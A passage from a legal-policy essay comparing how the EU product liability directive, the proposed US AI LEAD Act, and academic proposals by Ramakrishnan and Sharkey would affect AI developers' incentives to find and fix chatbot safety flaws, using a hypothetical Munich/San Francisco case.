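- If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the injured person has to show only that it is likely (Article 10(4)). The preamble gives explaining the inner workings of an AI system as an example.
- A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect (Article 11(1)(e)), but the court judges this by the most advanced knowledge available, whatever the company itself knew.

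These provisions answer Shavell's worry about companies that avoid learning of a danger so that they can't be negligent. They only partly answer the worry about past victims. Someone injured last year would still want this year's test results, but needs them less if they only have to show that a defect is likely. A developer can rebut all these presumptions, and will often need good test records to do so.

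One successful claim may also help many other claimants. The preamble says that courts should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Users of the same version of a chatbot could make that argument. Member states must also publish final appeal judgments. In *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) expect that this could lead to further suits.

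### How far member states have got

Many countries are late. By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no publicly known progress.

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, scheduled a vote on modernizing product liability law for October 8, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The governing coalition announced that week that the law had passed (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Nicolas (2026) wrote on December 1, in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, that it would cover apps and AI systems from December 9. Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

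In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself. Courts there will apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive where the national law's wording allows.

The national laws will also differ on points that affect developers. Finland's draft leaves out the defense for undiscoverable flaws, while Germany keeps it. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to create new documents from existing information, whereas Finland's limits such orders to how the company presents evidence it already has. Finland and Sweden may make the presumption for technically difficult cases easier to obtain, although Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows this. A developer that offers the same chatbot everywhere will probably have to plan for the strictest law.

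### One flaw in Munich and San Francisco

Suppose that in January 2027 a California developer releases a chatbot whose self-harm filter stops working after fifty messages. In February, Lena in Munich and Sam in San Francisco are injured in suicide attempts after long conversations with it. An engineer discovers the flaw in March, and the developer retrains the model in April. Lena sues in Germany and Sam sues in California.

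| | Sam, California state court | The same claim in a federal court that applies Rule 407 | Lena, German court under the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chatbot a product? | Open to dispute | Open to dispute | Yes |
| Can the April retraining help prove a defect? | Yes, for strict liability | Generally no | Yes, but not by itself |
| Can the plaintiff get the March findings? | Yes, unless privileged | Yes, unless privileged | Probably, if the claim is plausible |
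| What if the developer withholds them? | The judge can impose penalties | The judge can impose penalties | The court presumes a defect |
| Are punitive damages possible? | Yes | Yes | The directive provides for none |

Suppose the developer had done nothing in March, and in June the flaw injured two more people, one in California and one in Germany. The California victim could use the engineer's discovery to seek punitive damages. The German victim's claim under the directive would be much like Lena's, because strict liability doesn't depend on what the company knew. (That knowledge does matter under Germany's separate negligence law, and German courts have long expected manufacturers to keep watching for dangers after a sale.) A dated record of the discovery is therefore less dangerous to the developer under the directive than in California, but ignoring the discovery is also less dangerous.

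The break-even model from earlier shows how these differences can have opposing effects. In this example, each place has 40 past victims and the fix costs $1 million. For California, assumed figures are that news of the fix raises each past victim's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, future victims win 40 percent of the time, and the average award is $1 million. The fix then pays for itself if it prevents more than 12.5 injuries, with 10 needed to offset the expected increase in awards to past victims and 2.5 to cover the cost of the fix.

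In Germany, suppose news of the fix adds only 5 percentage points to past victims' chances of winning, because the judge can't rely on it alone, and future victims win half the time. Awards there tend to be much lower, so suppose the average is $100,000. The fix would then have to prevent only 4 injuries to offset its effect on past claims, but another 20 to cover its cost. The total of 24 is almost twice the California figure.

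These numbers are invented, but they show that a law can nearly remove a company's fear of making a fix and still put little pressure on it to pay for one. In practice, one retraining usually covers users in both places, so the developer would compare its cost with the combined savings.

### The AI LEAD Act

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. attorney general sue developers in federal court. Developers could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product or, under strict liability, an unreasonably dangerous defect. They could not use their terms of service to make users waive these rights. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

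In a statement published by Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, Durbin predicted that the bill would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind." It would do so mainly before release, because it creates no duty to update a product, recall it or warn people about it after a sale, and defects are judged as of "the time of sale or distribution."

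That phrase is hard to apply to a chatbot. If the developer distributes the chatbot only once, at release, it would not be liable for a flaw that nobody could have avoided then, even if the flaw became avoidable later. If it distributes the chatbot again each time someone opens it, it has to take account of what it has learned since release. Judge Bloom's remark that Tesla could have updated Autopilot at almost any time before the crash supports the second reading. For warnings, the bill instead uses the time when the product "left the developer's control", which may never come for a chatbot that runs on the developer's computers.

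The bill has no repair rule, so Rule 407 would apply in federal court. But the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and Californians could presumably still sue under state law and use a later fix as evidence, as *Ault* allows. A developer deciding whether to fix a flaw would therefore have nearly the same worry as before.

Two other provisions would affect how much a fix matters as proof. The first would usually require a plaintiff claiming defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative existed at the time of sale. The developer's own fix is the most obvious example, so lawyers would argue more often about whether the developer had disputed that an alternative was feasible. The second would let jurors infer a defect without proof of a specific one, if the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes don't fully explain it. A plaintiff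 who can rely on that inference would have less need for the fix as evidence.

The bill does encourage one kind of later fix. A business that substantially modifies a developer's model becomes liable as a developer itself, but the definition of substantial modification excludes changes that solely reduce "a new or additional risk." A company that runs a tutoring app could therefore add a self-harm filter with less fear of becoming liable as a developer.

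The bill would also apply to injuries that happened before it passed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* objects that this may be unfair. Covering past injuries could also discourage developers from fixing flaws. It could add claimants whose injuries a fix can no longer prevent, and if courts might admit evidence of the fix, each of these claimants makes the fix legally more expensive.

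A senator who wanted the bill to encourage fixes could add a duty to correct known dangers in any product the developer still controls, along with a version of Article 7(3). Criminal penalties would be riskier. They would make ignoring a known flaw much more dangerous for a company, but Arlen's argument about corporate crime would apply directly, since a company that looked harder for flaws would also be gathering evidence for prosecutors.

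### A malfunction rule within negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis for suing AI developers. Plaintiffs often struggle to prove carelessness because they must identify what the developer should have done differently in training a very complicated model. Ramakrishnan would therefore borrow a malfunction doctrine from product liability. If a model behaves much as a human criminal or deliberate wrongdoer would, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

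A chatbot that helped a teenager plan a suicide would probably qualify, since helping someone do that is a crime in many places, but one that gave a clumsy answer about grief would not. The plaintiff in the first case would still have to persuade the jury, and the developer could show how carefully it had tested the model.

This would change how courts treat a later fix, especially in California. If most AI cases became negligence cases, developers there would regain the protection they lack under *Ault* in strict liability cases. Plaintiffs would lose the fix as evidence but could use the malfunction doctrine instead. Jurors could hear what the chatbot did to the plaintiff without hearing how the company later changed it. That seems better than the rule in *Ault*, because the transcript of the conversation is usually stronger evidence than the fix, and using it doesn't discourage repairs.

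But the trade would work only if negligence largely replaced strict liability. If plaintiffs could bring both claims, they would keep using *Ault* for the strict liability claim.

Fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, an effect of liability that Ramakrishnan calls "perverse." Ramakrishnan doesn't expect better liability rules to prevent this, which matters because society depends heavily on developers to discover new risks. The article concludes that government or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are investigating properly before anyone is hurt.

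### Lawsuits as a source of information for regulators

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, is more hopeful about what lawsuits reveal. Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, takes medical products as a model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs before they reach patients, and patients injured by those drugs can often sue afterward. When regulators don't yet know enough about a new technology to write good rules, they can learn what went wrong from injured people's lawsuits and use this to write better rules.

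Sharkey also wants the FDA to focus less on approving AI medical devices before sale and more on monitoring them afterward, because they change as they learn from use. The same approach would suit a chatbot whose developer updates it every few weeks. If a regulator regularly received data on how often the chatbot failed, it could ask the developer to fix the problem before any victim sued.

The two professors are largely describing different kinds of information when one argues that liability produces it and the other that liability suppresses it. A lawsuit can reveal a danger that has already injured someone, as the Raines' suit did, but it is much less likely to reveal one that a developer could find only by searching for it. Even when someone has been injured, a settlement may keep further information from coming out, as happened when *Garcia* ended before trial. Lawsuits therefore work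 better as a supplement to monitoring than as a substitute for it.

A legislature that adopted this monitoring model would still have to decide whether to bar plaintiffs from using developers' reports in court, as CIRCIA does for reports of cyber incidents.

| Reform | Cost of leaving a flaw | Cost of admitting a flaw | Later fix as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Higher | Higher because of disclosure, partly offset by easier proof for victims | Never enough by itself |
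| AI LEAD Act | Higher, mainly for flaws present at release | Little changed | Rule 407 applies in federal court; state rules survive |
| Malfunction doctrine (Ramakrishnan) | Higher for serious misbehavior | Lower for harm already visible in a transcript; little changed for other risks | Matters less |
| Liability joined to monitoring (Sharkey) | Higher if the regulator acts on the data | Depends on who may use the reports | Unchanged |

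### Withdrawn products and defensive features

Broader liability could make developers too cautious. A company might stop offering a useful product, or add features that protect it from lawsuits but do little for users. A chatbot that ends every conversation mentioning death would rarely cause its developer legal trouble, but people couldn't use it to talk about a parent's funeral, and few of them would sue over that.

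This has happened with other products. In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led two of its three American manufacturers to leave the market, and Congress responded by setting up a compensation fund. The vaccine protected many people who never paid for it, so its makers faced the full cost of injuries while collecting only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about AI and sees it as a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability, since benefits to other people are easier to take into account under negligence.

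Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are also divided over bringing back separate liability rules for AI. A Green member answered the concern about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

The comparison is fair for a flaw with no benefits, but many disputed chatbot features have benefits. A better reply is that liability after an injury usually leaves companies freer than a requirement to get approval first. Sharkey cites the law professor Thomas Merrill, who compared fracking in the United States and Europe. American companies went ahead with it and many of the feared harms never appeared, while in Europe worries about the risks stopped it. Merrill thought the American approach had worked better.

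Withdrawing a product can also be the right fix. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors took away something some teenagers enjoyed, but it came after a year of milder measures. And the directive makes a long list of warnings, the easiest defensive feature to add, much less useful for avoiding liability.

The objection is strongest against making developers pay for every injury connected with a useful product, including injuries they could not have prevented at a reasonable cost. It is much weaker against holding them liable for not fixing a known flaw when a cheap fix exists, because they can make the fix and keep selling the product.
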